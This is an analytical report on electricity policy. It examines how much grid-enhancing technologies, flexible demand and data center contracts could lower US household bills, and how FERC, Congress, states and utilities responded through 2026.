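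The only measured saving is also the smallest. The British projects would also save each customer very little. The £20 million a year promised from sensors and the £56 million a year forecast for power flow devices would together come to less than £3 a year for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households. Cheap sensors can still be a good investment, but success on a single power line makes almost no difference to a customer's bill.

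### The most that congestion relief could save

Arent and colleagues put the national cost of congestion in recent years at $5 billion to $20 billion a year. Dividing by annual sales gives a rough ceiling on what customers could save if every full line in the country had room to spare:

$5 billion ÷ 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours = 0.125 cents per kilowatt-hour

$20 billion ÷ 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours = 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour

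The example household could save between $1.10 and $4.50 a month. The average US electricity price rose by about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, so even the largest saving would not have offset that year's increase.

The range comes from the Grid Strategies series, where the lowest annual figure since 2016 is $6.4 billion, in 2019, and the highest is $20.8 billion, in 2022. Shreve and colleagues attribute the 2022 peak largely to the price of natural gas. When gas is expensive, replacing cheap distant power with a local gas plant costs more, even if the lines are no fuller. The $12.3 billion for 2024 is a better guide to an ordinary year.

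About a third of that total is extrapolated. Market monitors in the seven regions with organized markets reported $8.3 billion, and Shreve and colleagues used peak demand to scale that figure up to the whole country. The Energy Department's draft transmission study has nearly identical totals for 2022 to 2024, and Utility Dive reported that the department expects congestion costs to keep rising.

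The estimate also leaves out price differences between regions. Shreve and colleagues cite Berkeley Lab figures showing that several links between regions would be worth about $175 million a year per gigawatt of capacity. GETs can't capture most of that value because they can raise the limit of an existing line but can't connect regions that have no line between them.

### Who gets the congestion money

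The published totals measure congestion rent, not the extra cost of running expensive plants. Congestion rent is the price difference between the two ends of a full line multiplied by the power flowing through it. In the earlier example, a city gets 400 megawatts from a wind farm at $20 per megawatt-hour and 100 from a local gas plant at $60. The city pays the gas plant's price for all its power, which comes to $30,000 an hour. The wind farm receives $8,000 and the gas plant $6,000, leaving the grid operator with $16,000 in congestion rent.

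If the operator returns that money to the city's customers, they have less to gain from a bigger line:

| Share of rent returned | City's net cost per hour | Saving if the line could carry all 500 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 56% | $21,040 | $11,040 |
| All | $14,000 | $4,000 |

The first row shows that savings can exceed the ceiling. With no rent returned, the city saves $20,000, more than the $16,000 of rent, because power from the local plant also gets cheaper. But on a real network, prices may rise in an area with cheap plants once more power can leave it, and some customers then pay more.

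PJM returns part of the rent through auction revenue rights, which it allocates to the companies that supply customers. *FTR Market Issues* (Haas, 2025) explains that a supplier can use these rights to claim the congestion revenue on a path directly, or it can sell the claim at auction for a payment that depends on the auction price. If the congestion revenue turns out to be more than the buyer pays, the buyer keeps the difference.

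According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), customers got back 55.8 percent of the congestion costs they paid in the year to May 2025. The share has been as low as 32 percent and, in 2019/20, as high as 142 percent. The monitor wants customers to have the rights to all congestion revenue. That would have been worth about $890 million in the year to May 2025, or 0.11 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is roughly $1 a month for the example household. It would require a change in market rules but no new equipment.

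PJM's congestion rent rose from $1.75 billion in 2024 to $3.17 billion in 2025. The 2025 total equals 0.39 cents per kilowatt-hour of demand. If PJM returns a little over half of that, customers still pay about 0.17 cents, plus the extra cost of generation. For comparison, the total wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, to 8.3 cents.

The monitor's accounts suggest that full lines raise prices by more than the rent indicates. When PJM can't keep the flow on a line within its limit, its software adds a penalty to the price of power. These penalties contributed 0.57 cents per kilowatt-hour to the average energy price in 2025, up from 0.30 cents in 2024. Sensors or power flow controllers on the right lines could prevent some of them. Fuel accounted for 58 percent of that year's increase in the energy price, and the penalties for 16 percent.

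### How much of it GETs could remove

Shreve and colleagues write that grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) can cut congestion costs by half. They took that figure from an earlier Brattle study and prepared their report for the Connected Grid Initiative, so the figure is better treated as an optimistic case than as an average. Halving 2024 congestion costs would save 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour before any rent is returned. The cost of the equipment hardly changes that saving, since the studies they cite often find that it pays for itself within two years.

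Extra capacity saves money only in the hours when a line would otherwise be full, so a sensor that shows plenty of extra capacity on an average day may save nothing.

Some of the same savings could come from other measures. In the central US, MISO's market monitor calculated that consistent use of ambient-adjusted ratings would have saved $500 million over 2023 and 2024, about 14 percent of congestion there. FERC already requires those ratings, so that part of the savings can't be credited to dynamic ratings. Overlapping planned outages of lines and power plants caused another $540 million of MISO's congestion in 2024, and scheduling them better might be cheaper than any hardware. MISO approves outages on reliability grounds without considering their cost, whereas New England's operator can take cost into account.

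Reductions in congestion may not last, either. Congestion in Texas fell by about 20 percent in 2024, when 5 gigawatts of new batteries came into use. But in the first half of 2025, congestion at the ten worst places on the network alone cost nearly $1.5 billion, compared with $1.9 billion for the whole network in all of 2024.

### Where the savings would be

Congestion costs vary widely by region, which a national average does not show. Texas, MISO, PJM and the Southwest Power Pool each had between $1.75 billion and $1.9 billion in congestion costs in 2024, together 87 percent of the total reported by the seven organized markets. The Southwest Power Pool serves far less demand than PJM, so congestion there costs much more per kilowatt-hour.

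In New England the total was $37 million. If all of it disappeared, the region's roughly 15 million people would save about $2.50 each in a year. Electricity in New England is expensive for other reasons, and GETs would do little about them. (New England's operator does point out that weak lines keep developers from building in Maine. That cost does not appear as congestion, because the plants don't exist.)

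The savings a utility reports from sensors depend as much on when it installs them as on where. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* reports $2.0 billion of congestion in PJM in the first three months of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier and more than in all of 2024. A utility could report very large savings if it installed sensors just before such a winter, but might report almost none if it installed them just after.

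### Brattle's model utility

Flexible demand could save customers more than congestion relief because it can reduce spending on power plants and local wires as well as on transmission. The Brattle study is the most complete attempt to estimate how those savings would change rates. Hledik and colleagues wrote it for GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, and coalition members reviewed a draft.

Their model utility has a peak of 3,000 megawatts and an average rate of 14 cents. It gains 1,000 megawatts of new demand, half of it a large customer such as a data center and half of it smaller loads such as electric cars. New capacity costs 30 percent more than the utility's existing capacity, but the new customers pay rates based on the old, lower costs. The effect on everyone's rate is:

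change in rate = (cost of serving new demand + cost of flexibility − revenue from new demand) ÷ total sales

Hledik and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers. Suppose new customers bring in $450 million a year and total sales are 18 terawatt-hours. If serving them takes $500 million of conventional investment, the $50 million shortfall raises the rate by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility spends $30 million on flexibility and needs only $350 million of conventional investment, the $70 million surplus lowers the rate by 0.4 cents.

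The full model gives these results:

| | No growth | Growth, conventional investment | Growth, better use of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of generating capacity in use | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate (cents) | 14.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Utility's yearly earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |
| Time to connect new demand | – | 5–10 years | 1–5 years |

The study's "10 percent" improvement in utilization is 10 percentage points, from 43 to 53 percent, which means the utility would use its plants almost a quarter more heavily. Hledik and colleagues put the national average at 50 percent and say it has been flat for at least a decade, so an improvement this large has no recent national precedent.

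Two assumptions account for most of the result. The first is that half of the large customer's 500 megawatts needs no new infrastructure, because the customer cuts its use at the peak or supplies its own power, at no cost to the utility. The second is that the utility can assemble 500 megawatts of batteries, smart thermostats, managed car charging and similar resources for $50 per kilowatt a year. That price is low because Hledik and colleagues assume that technology companies or participating households pay part of the cost.

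By comparison, PJM's July auction price comes to $119 per kilowatt a year. If the utility had to pay that much, its costs would rise by about $35 million, and the rate reduction would shrink from 3.4 percent to about 2 percent. The reduction would disappear at roughly $220 per kilowatt.

Hledik and colleagues also tested less favorable assumptions one at a time, including half as many small resources, twice the cost and no benefit to local wires. Rates still fell in each case, but a real utility could face several of these conditions at once. In the most favorable case, all 1,000 megawatts connect without new infrastructure and rates fall by 11 percent.

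The national figure of $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years is an extrapolation from this one imaginary utility. Hledik and colleagues estimate savings of $11 billion to $17 billion a year by 2030, if national sales grow by 20 to 30 percent, and multiply by ten. The 2030 date applies only to the extrapolation, since the model adds all the new demand in a single, unspecified year. The yearly savings are 2 or 3 percent of what Americans now pay for electricity. That is a little less than the model's 3.4 percent, most likely because the model utility's sales grow by more than a third, faster than in the national forecasts.

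Hledik and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out aging equipment and changes in gas prices, so a customer could see the predicted benefit and still get a higher bill. They also warn that where demand grows much faster than supply, as in PJM, capacity prices may stay high even if a local utility reduces its peak. Because the modeled savings don't come from GETs, the study supports only the demand response half of the Columbia argument.

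As the earnings row in the table shows, the utility would earn $45 million a year less by using its grid better than by building, even though the model lets shareholders keep a tenth of the net savings from the small resources. The customers' 3.4 percent saving therefore depends on the company choosing the less profitable option or a regulator requiring it.

### The NIPSCO and DTE contracts

The largest household savings in the Columbia commentary come from utilities' contracts with data centers. NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana, projects that its agreements to supply Amazon's data centers will save households $7 to $9 a month by 2032. DTE, which serves the Detroit area, estimates that its data center contracts could reduce residential costs by 8 percent. Michigan's regulator approved those contracts in December 2025, with conditions meant to protect other customers.

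Neither projection depends on GETs or demand response. The savings come from a very large new customer that pays more than it costs to serve. The surplus goes toward costs that other customers would otherwise cover. NIPSCO uses what EPRI calls the "GenCo model", in which a separate company builds power plants for data centers to keep their costs separate from other customers' costs.

Millican and colleagues don't give the terms of either deal. A made-up contract shows why the minimum payments and exit fees they favor matter. A utility builds plants for a data center at a cost of $200 million a year, and the data center expects to pay $300 million. The example ignores fuel.

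| What happens | Data center pays | Left over for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| It uses all the power it planned to | $300 million | $100 million |
| It uses half, with no minimum payment | $150 million | −$50 million |
| It uses half, with an 80% minimum payment | $240 million | $40 million |
| It closes, with no exit fee | Nothing | −$200 million |

The projected savings correspond to the first row. Other customers can lose more in a bad year than they gain in a good one, so the promised savings of $7 to $9 a month depend on the minimum payment and the exit fee. Millican and colleagues repeat Berkeley Lab's caution that the two figures are projections, not results, and that the new types of contract may not protect other customers well enough.

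### Whether costs can still shift

In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings on data center rates and questioned whether regulators can separate data centers' energy costs from other customers' bills at all.

But a contract covers only some of the costs, and the rest are divided among all customers by formula. Suppose the data center in the example also needs a new transmission line that costs $50 million a year, and the regulator divides that cost according to each customer's share of peak demand. If the data center accounts for 20 percent of the peak, it pays $10 million and everyone else pays $40 million. That would cancel the $40 million surplus in the third row of the table. The utility could still truthfully say that the contract benefits other customers, because the line appears elsewhere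 on the bill. A separate generating company like NIPSCO's doesn't solve this, since the power still travels over shared wires.

Supporters of the DTE contracts can reasonably reply that Martin and Peskoe's review did not evaluate them, since it was published in March 2025, before Michigan approved them. Minimum payments and exit fees address the risk that a data center uses less power than planned or leaves. Regulators can also assign the cost of a new line to the customer that needs it. And they have set rates for steel mills for a century, even though the cost of serving any large customer can never be perfectly separated from the cost of serving everyone else.

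That reply works for costs that regulators can see. Martin and Peskoe want the details of these contracts to be public and open to rigorous scrutiny, and a utility that expects its customers to gain would struggle to give a good reason to object. Millican and colleagues also want state commissions to check whether the savings appear. A commission would have to compare bills with an estimate of what they would have been without the data center, including its share of new lines and any effect on wholesale prices. A lower charge on one part of the bill would not be enough to show that customers had saved money overall.

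## How regulators and utilities have responded

In the Brattle Group's model, customers save money only if a utility chooses the less profitable option or a regulator requires it. Regulators had begun pushing utilities toward that option before the Columbia commentary came out on 23 June 2026. FERC, the federal energy regulator, issued its main orders on data centers and other large loads on 18 June, so the commentary can't have prompted them. Millican and colleagues still described FERC's decision as expected by June.

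In response, the American Public Power Association published a summary of the commentary and the roundtables, without endorsing or disputing the recommendations. The summary first says roundtable participants concluded that large loads had lowered prices in "many locations", but later says "some locations".

### Why a utility may prefer the expensive project

Regulators typically allow American utilities a return on equity of 9 to 10 percent. Equity is the part of an investment that shareholders pay for, and lenders provide the rest. The yearly profit on a project is:

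profit = undepreciated cost × shareholders' share × allowed return

Suppose a $100 million line and a $5 million set of sensors would each remove the same $20 million a year of congestion. Shareholders pay for half of either project and earn 9.5 percent, while lenders earn 5 percent. The line lasts 40 years and the sensors last 10. Without taxes and running costs, the first year looks like this:

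| | New line | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | $100 million | $5 million |
| Shareholders' profit | $4.75 million | $0.24 million |
| Total charge to customers | $9.75 million | $0.86 million |
| Customers' saving after that charge | $10.25 million | $19.14 million |

Customers gain almost twice as much from the sensors, but shareholders earn 20 times as much from the line. Over 40 years, shareholders would earn about $97 million from the line and about $5 million from four successive sets of sensors.

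The comparison somewhat overstates the incentive, because shareholders also put 20 times as much money into the line and could have invested it elsewhere. They gain only if the allowed return exceeds the return they would have accepted. If they would have accepted 7.5 percent, the extra profit is worth about $9 million in today's money for the line and $0.2 million for one set of sensors.

A utility that already has more to build than it can easily finance also gives up little profit by using sensors on one line. AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, nearly enough to triple its peak, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). It will have plenty of construction to earn a return on. PPL, too, put sensors on its lines under the ordinary profit rules.

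In their March white paper, Arent and colleagues identify a second and possibly more important problem. Transmission owners don't bear most of the cost of congestion, because it passes through the wholesale market to consumers. Even a utility with no preference for big projects therefore has little financial reason to relieve a congested line.

### Paying utilities for results

One version of performance-based regulation is shared savings, in which the company that relieves congestion keeps part of what customers save. A bill in Congress, the Advancing GETs Act, would apply this approach to grid-enhancing technologies. The company's share would be 10 to 25 percent of the savings over three years, according to LegisTrack's *Advancing GETs Act of 2025*.

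In the example, a 25 percent share would pay $5 million a year for three years, worth about $13 million in today's money. That is more than the $9 million extra profit on the line, but a 10 percent share would be worth only about $5 million. The two options break even at a share of about 17 percent, near the middle of the bill's range, so the bill could change a utility's choice only if the share were higher. The *Advancing Grid-Enhancing Technologies Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also directs the payment to the "developer" of the technology. If the developer is an outside company, the utility's own incentive does not change.

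Measuring the savings would be difficult. PPL's sensors coincided with a $64 million drop in congestion costs between two winters, and a 25 percent share of that would be $16 million. If the sensors caused only a tenth of the drop, customers would have paid $16 million to save $6.4 million. A workable scheme needs an estimate of what congestion would have cost without the sensors, given the same weather and fuel prices.

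Arent and colleagues also describe price caps, under which a regulator fixes what the utility can charge for several years and the utility keeps whatever it saves. If the cap allowed $9.75 million a year for the new line and the utility installed sensors instead, it would keep almost $9 million a year until the regulator reset the cap. It would keep even more by doing nothing, so the regulator also has to require a result, such as a minimum amount of power that the network must be able to carry.

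The other option is a mandate. Arent and colleagues would first require publicly owned utilities, which have no shareholders, to install GETs wherever these are the cheapest solution. Successful projects could then be evidence for rules covering private companies. This seems sensible, but a mandate depends on an honest comparison of costs, and the utility usually holds the data. Vendors often can't see where a network is congested or how power divides among its lines, so they can't easily show that a utility has overlooked a cheaper solution.

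### Britain's mixed record

Britain has used performance-based regulation for its transmission companies since 2013. The regulator, Ofgem, sets an allowance that covers capital and running costs together, and a company that spends less keeps part of the difference. If a company had an allowance of £100 million for a line, did the job with £5 million of sensors and kept a third of the saving, it would gain almost £32 million. (In practice, Ofgem can take back money for large projects that a company doesn't build.)

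That rewards saving money much more strongly than the American formula does, but a company gains just as much by persuading the regulator that a job will cost more than it does. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded in 2020 that the first round of these controls had given customers good service at a higher cost than necessary. Ofgem shortened the next period from eight years to five, which limits how long customers overpay if an allowance is too generous.

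Britain's scheme for rewarding companies that reduce constraint costs looks more promising as a model for GETs. It addresses congestion directly, and the system operator has confirmed the savings that SSEN Transmission reported. But those savings came from one region with severe constraints, and the scheme also rewards changes unrelated to GETs. Arent and colleagues note that Australia has moved in the same direction, while adoption in the United States remains limited.

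### The slow start of Orders 881 and 1920

FERC has relied more on requirements than on incentives. Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires ambient-adjusted transmission line ratings, which change with the air temperature. According to *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request* (Fernandez, 2025), grid operators need hourly ratings for the next ten days and at least four seasonal ratings a year for later periods.

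Every grid operator missed the July 2025 deadline for adopting ambient-adjusted transmission ratings. Energy Central's *PJM is now using ambient-adjusted transmission ratings* reports that on 4 March 2026 PJM became the first to adopt them across its system. The Southwest Power Pool and the operators in New England and California planned to follow later that year.

Other grid operators will take longer. New York's asked for a date as late as 31 December 2028 so that it could upgrade its hardware and software, according to FERC (2024). FERC also gave MISO, in the central US, more time. A commissioner who agreed with that decision wrote that the delays were industry-wide and beyond MISO's control.

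MISO's market monitor estimates that the delays cost customers about $250 million a year in MISO alone. The delayed technology needs only a temperature forecast and a calculation, so it is simpler than the sensors that the Columbia commentary recommends. If software and procedures can delay it for years, a rule requiring dynamic ratings would probably take even longer.

In June 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked for comment on requiring transmission line ratings that reflect the sun's position, cloud cover and wind forecasts. It did so in an advance notice, a step that comes before a formal proposal, in docket RM24-6. Dozens of comments came in, and commenters disagreed on how fast to move. RTO Insider listed no later step as of February 2026. Since Laura Swett became chairman, FERC has closed several rulemakings it considered stale, but it did not name this one,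 so the rule may still be under consideration.

Order 1920, issued in 2024, requires regions to plan transmission at least 20 years ahead. Planners must consider dynamic line ratings, advanced power flow control, advanced conductors and transmission switching alongside new lines, but they can reject all four.

Compliance is at an early stage here too. FERC extended the original June 2025 deadline for every region, according to Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *FERC Docket Tracker*. PJM filed its regional compliance plan in December 2025, but its deadline for coordinating with New York and New England is June 2027. The 20-year planning process is therefore unlikely to put much new equipment on the grid before 2030.

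### FERC's orders on large loads

The large-load proceeding, RM26-4, began in October 2025, when the Energy Department told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large customers. According to the law firm White & Case's alert *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the department suggested that the rules cover loads of 20 megawatts or more and require them to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

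On 18 June 2026, FERC issued six "show cause" orders, one to each grid operator it regulates, instead of writing a national rule. Each operator had to defend its tariff, the document that sets its terms and prices, or say how it would fix the tariff. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

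The order to PJM would cover new commercial and industrial customers of at least 50 megawatts that connect at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC's preliminary view is that PJM's tariff needs:

- a study of each request that takes no more than 60 to 90 days;
- an evaluation of GETs in every study, whether or not the customer asks for one;
- an agreement that makes the customer's supplier responsible for upgrade costs if a data center is late or never arrives;
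- transmission service for customers that can limit their use when the grid is short;
- equipment that lets PJM disconnect a large load remotely when reliability requires it.

FERC defines GETs broadly, including dynamic line ratings, power flow control and advanced conductors, as well as raising towers and several devices that support voltage. If the planner chooses a conventional upgrade instead of a GET, the study has to show why GETs would not work or would not be cheaper or faster. FERC states that it is "not mandating" the use of GETs.

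This is still only a duty to consider GETs, but it could have more effect than Order 1920 because the explanation goes to someone with a reason to object. A data center company that could start a year earlier with new sensors or wire has a lot of money at stake, while a household that pays slightly more because of congestion is unlikely to read the study. FERC cites an industry estimate that these technologies often take one to three years, which is longer than the commentary's "months" and closer to what PPL experienced.

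FERC also wants PJM to consider a customer's flexibility when deciding what upgrades that customer needs. It has already required three new kinds of transmission service in PJM for data centers that share a site with a power plant. One is temporary service until upgrades are complete. The other two let the customer contract for a fixed amount of firm or interruptible power from the grid. A 300-megawatt data center with 200 megawatts of its own generation could reserve only 100 megawatts if it has controls that keep it within that limit. FERC set the main terms of these services in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). It now wants something similar for flexible data centers without a power plant on site.

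The June orders have two large gaps. First, they don't cover the roughly one-third of Americans who live outside the organized markets, as Castor (2026) pointed out in a House subcommittee. FERC has left RM26-4 open so that it can deal with those areas later. Second, consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order fails to address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). Part of FERC's answer is that it can set transmission rates and require PJM to publish what each upgrade costs, but states decide how to divide those costs among households and businesses.

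FERC has done less for demand response from ordinary customers. Commissioner Judy Chang told a meeting that 2026 had to be "the year of load flexibility", Utility Dive reported. But according to PRIA (2026), a site that tracks federal rules, FERC in April dropped a review of the rule that lets states bar companies from combining customers' demand cuts and selling them in wholesale markets, leaving the rule in force.

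### PJM's plan for large loads

PJM had been working on its own rules since August 2025, when it opened a fast-track process that produced twelve competing proposals. Its board chose a package that would speed up connections for new power plants, improve the demand forecast and let large loads choose between bringing their own new capacity and accepting power cuts when PJM asked for them. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*, FERC turned down a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted PJM to be able to make large loads wait until it had the capacity to serve them.

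On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the "bring your own new capacity" rules. FERC reasoned that cutting off large loads that lacked matching new generation would intrude on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

FERC's own request for remote disconnection seems to differ from PJM's plan in the reason for cutting power. In June, FERC wanted to protect the transmission system in an emergency. PJM's plan would have made a customer's access to power depend on whether it had provided a power plant, which looks more like regulating retail service and the supply of generation, both of which are state responsibilities.

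The decision removed the measure that would have done most to make flexibility a condition of service in PJM. Voluntary arrangements such as Google's contract with Voltus can continue, but they don't oblige anyone else to take part. The 13 states could impose similar terms themselves. If they didn't agree on the terms, though, data centers could choose the state with the easiest rules, while everyone in the region shared the effect on capacity prices.

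PJM tried again on 16 November, when the grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. It proposed a single one-year review of large loads and power plants together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is at least four times as long as the study FERC had in mind, but a joint review could still save time overall if it identifies a site where a new plant and a new data center need fewer upgrades together than apart. In August, PJM's Bielak had also outlined a process for offering large loads both firm and non-firm transmission service (Bielak, 2026, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*).

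Other operators focused their November filings on flexibility, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information. The Southwest Power Pool is further along and already offers a 90-day study for large loads with designated generation, which FERC cited as a good example in June. Parties normally have 30 days to comment on the November filings, so FERC is unlikely to settle the new terms before PJM's capacity auction on 9 December.

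The Energy Department also said in an October filing that PJM should be able to track whether each project starts up, shrinks, is delayed or is dropped, so that the customers who cause the cost of new generation pay for it (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). Better tracking would help with the forecast too, where a single gigawatt of demand that may not materialize can be expensive for everyone.

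### Bills in Congress

Representative Kathy Castor of Florida introduced the Advancing GETs Act in April 2025 as H.R. 2703 (the Columbia white paper misprints the number as 2073). By June 2026 it had not moved past its first House committee, according to Congress Docket's *Advancing GETs Act of 2025*. The Senate version's last recorded step was in committee in April 2026. A second shared-savings bill, the SURGE Act, would have FERC write a rule for transmission utilities, which avoids the problem of who counts as the developer. Representative Sean Casten of Illinois introduced it in February 2026, and it went to the same House committee, according to U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7729* (2026).

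Bills that don't change how utilities make money have done better. On 21 July 2026 that committee approved several of them, as Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) reported:

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| High-Capacity Grid Act | Make FERC require advanced conductors in certain transmission projects | 49–0 |
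| Advanced Transmission Technology to Reduce Rates Act | Create a public source of information on new grid technology and offer utilities technical help | 39–10 |
| Load Forecasting Enhancement Act | Set up regional boards to improve demand forecasts | 47–0 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Make states consider charging large data centers the full cost of the upgrades they need | 52–0 |

Of these, the High-Capacity Grid Act most strongly supports the commentary's near-term measures, because it would require a technology instead of asking planners to consider it. Its sponsor, Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota, says it would apply to new interstate lines and rebuilds (Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak, *Fedorchak's High-Capacity Grid Act Advances*, 2026). That would make new construction more useful but wouldn't make a utility rewire a line it had planned to leave alone. Utilities can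 accept such a requirement because better wire costs more and they earn a return on what they spend.

Castor had more success with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which she sponsored with Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado. The House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). The bill compels little, which helps explain the near-unanimous vote. It would apply to data centers of 100 megawatts or more, and states would have to consider the standard but could decline to adopt it. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the November elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

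### Texas's SB6 and other state laws

Texas went further than Congress in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6 (SB6). It applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more on the grid run by ERCOT, most of which lies outside FERC's authority. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of their connection, show that they control the site and disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in Texas.

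The fee is unlikely to deter even a moderately speculative company. A 75-megawatt data center earning $2 an hour from each 400-watt chip could recover the fee in less than half an hour. The disclosure rule probably does more to keep the same project from appearing several times in the forecast. FERC suggested a similar rule to PJM in June.

SB6 also requires large customers that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility shut them off when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell those with enough backup generation to use it or to reduce their demand. The law separately creates a program that pays large customers to reduce demand voluntarily.

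These terms protect homes from blackouts, but they would do less to lower prices. The compulsory cuts apply only in emergencies, whereas the data centers in the Duke study cut back during an average of 177 hours a year to avoid raising the peak. If a data center has to disconnect only in an emergency, planners may still have to build for its full demand. Texas also has no capacity market like PJM's, so a lower peak can't reduce a capacity price there.

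State laws on GETs mostly require utilities to study them. Virginia, Minnesota and California all passed such laws in 2024. Virginia's law makes utilities assess GETs and advanced conductors in their long-term plans. Minnesota's law required owners of large transmission networks to report where congestion occurs and evaluate GETs as a remedy. California's Senate Bill 1006 requires regular studies of where GETs and new wire could add capacity.

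Minnesota's law is the most useful of the three to outsiders because it produces information that utilities otherwise tend to keep private. A vendor that knows which line is congested, and for how many hours, can at least propose a project to the utility. But none of the three laws requires a utility to choose the cheaper option or provides a financial reward for doing so.

More states have acted on cost allocation. Broadband Breakfast reports that Minnesota, Michigan, Virginia, Ohio, Texas, California, Wisconsin and Tennessee have adopted or advanced policies to make large customers pay more of the costs they cause.

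### The utilities' position

Utilities have reasons for caution besides profit. Arent and colleagues acknowledge that the people who run a grid can face severe consequences for a blackout, whereas they don't lose their jobs over ordinary congestion. Planning engineers are also busy with connection requests and construction, so small sensor projects must compete with much larger ones for their time. Data centers make this worse because they increase both the need for GETs and the number of connection requests engineers must handle.

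Okullo and colleagues drew on a user group of utilities and grid operators that already use GETs or plan to. Its members are therefore more favorable than the wider industry, but they still want clearer ways to model the equipment and to fit it into planning, markets and daily operations. PPL's experience supports their view, since it took far longer to put the ratings into use than to mount the sensors. A bonus for installing hardware would not have solved that problem, but a payment that began only when the ratings went live might have made solving it more urgent.

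Utility officials in 2026 have mostly asked for certainty about flexible demand. Silicon Valley Power, for example, insisted on controlling the breaker. Utilities have moved faster on contracts that protect their revenue. FERC credits Commonwealth Edison, PECO and the Dayton utility now called AES Ohio with voluntary agreements that make large customers responsible for the cost of upgrades. These agreements fit the existing business model because the utility builds the line, earns its return and has a customer bound to pay for it.

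Since June, new commercial activity has included Google's contract with Voltus and the alliance that Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed in September. Technology companies led both efforts, which concern flexible demand. Most of the new work on transmission has been in filings and studies, which do not yet show how many lines will get sensors or new wire.
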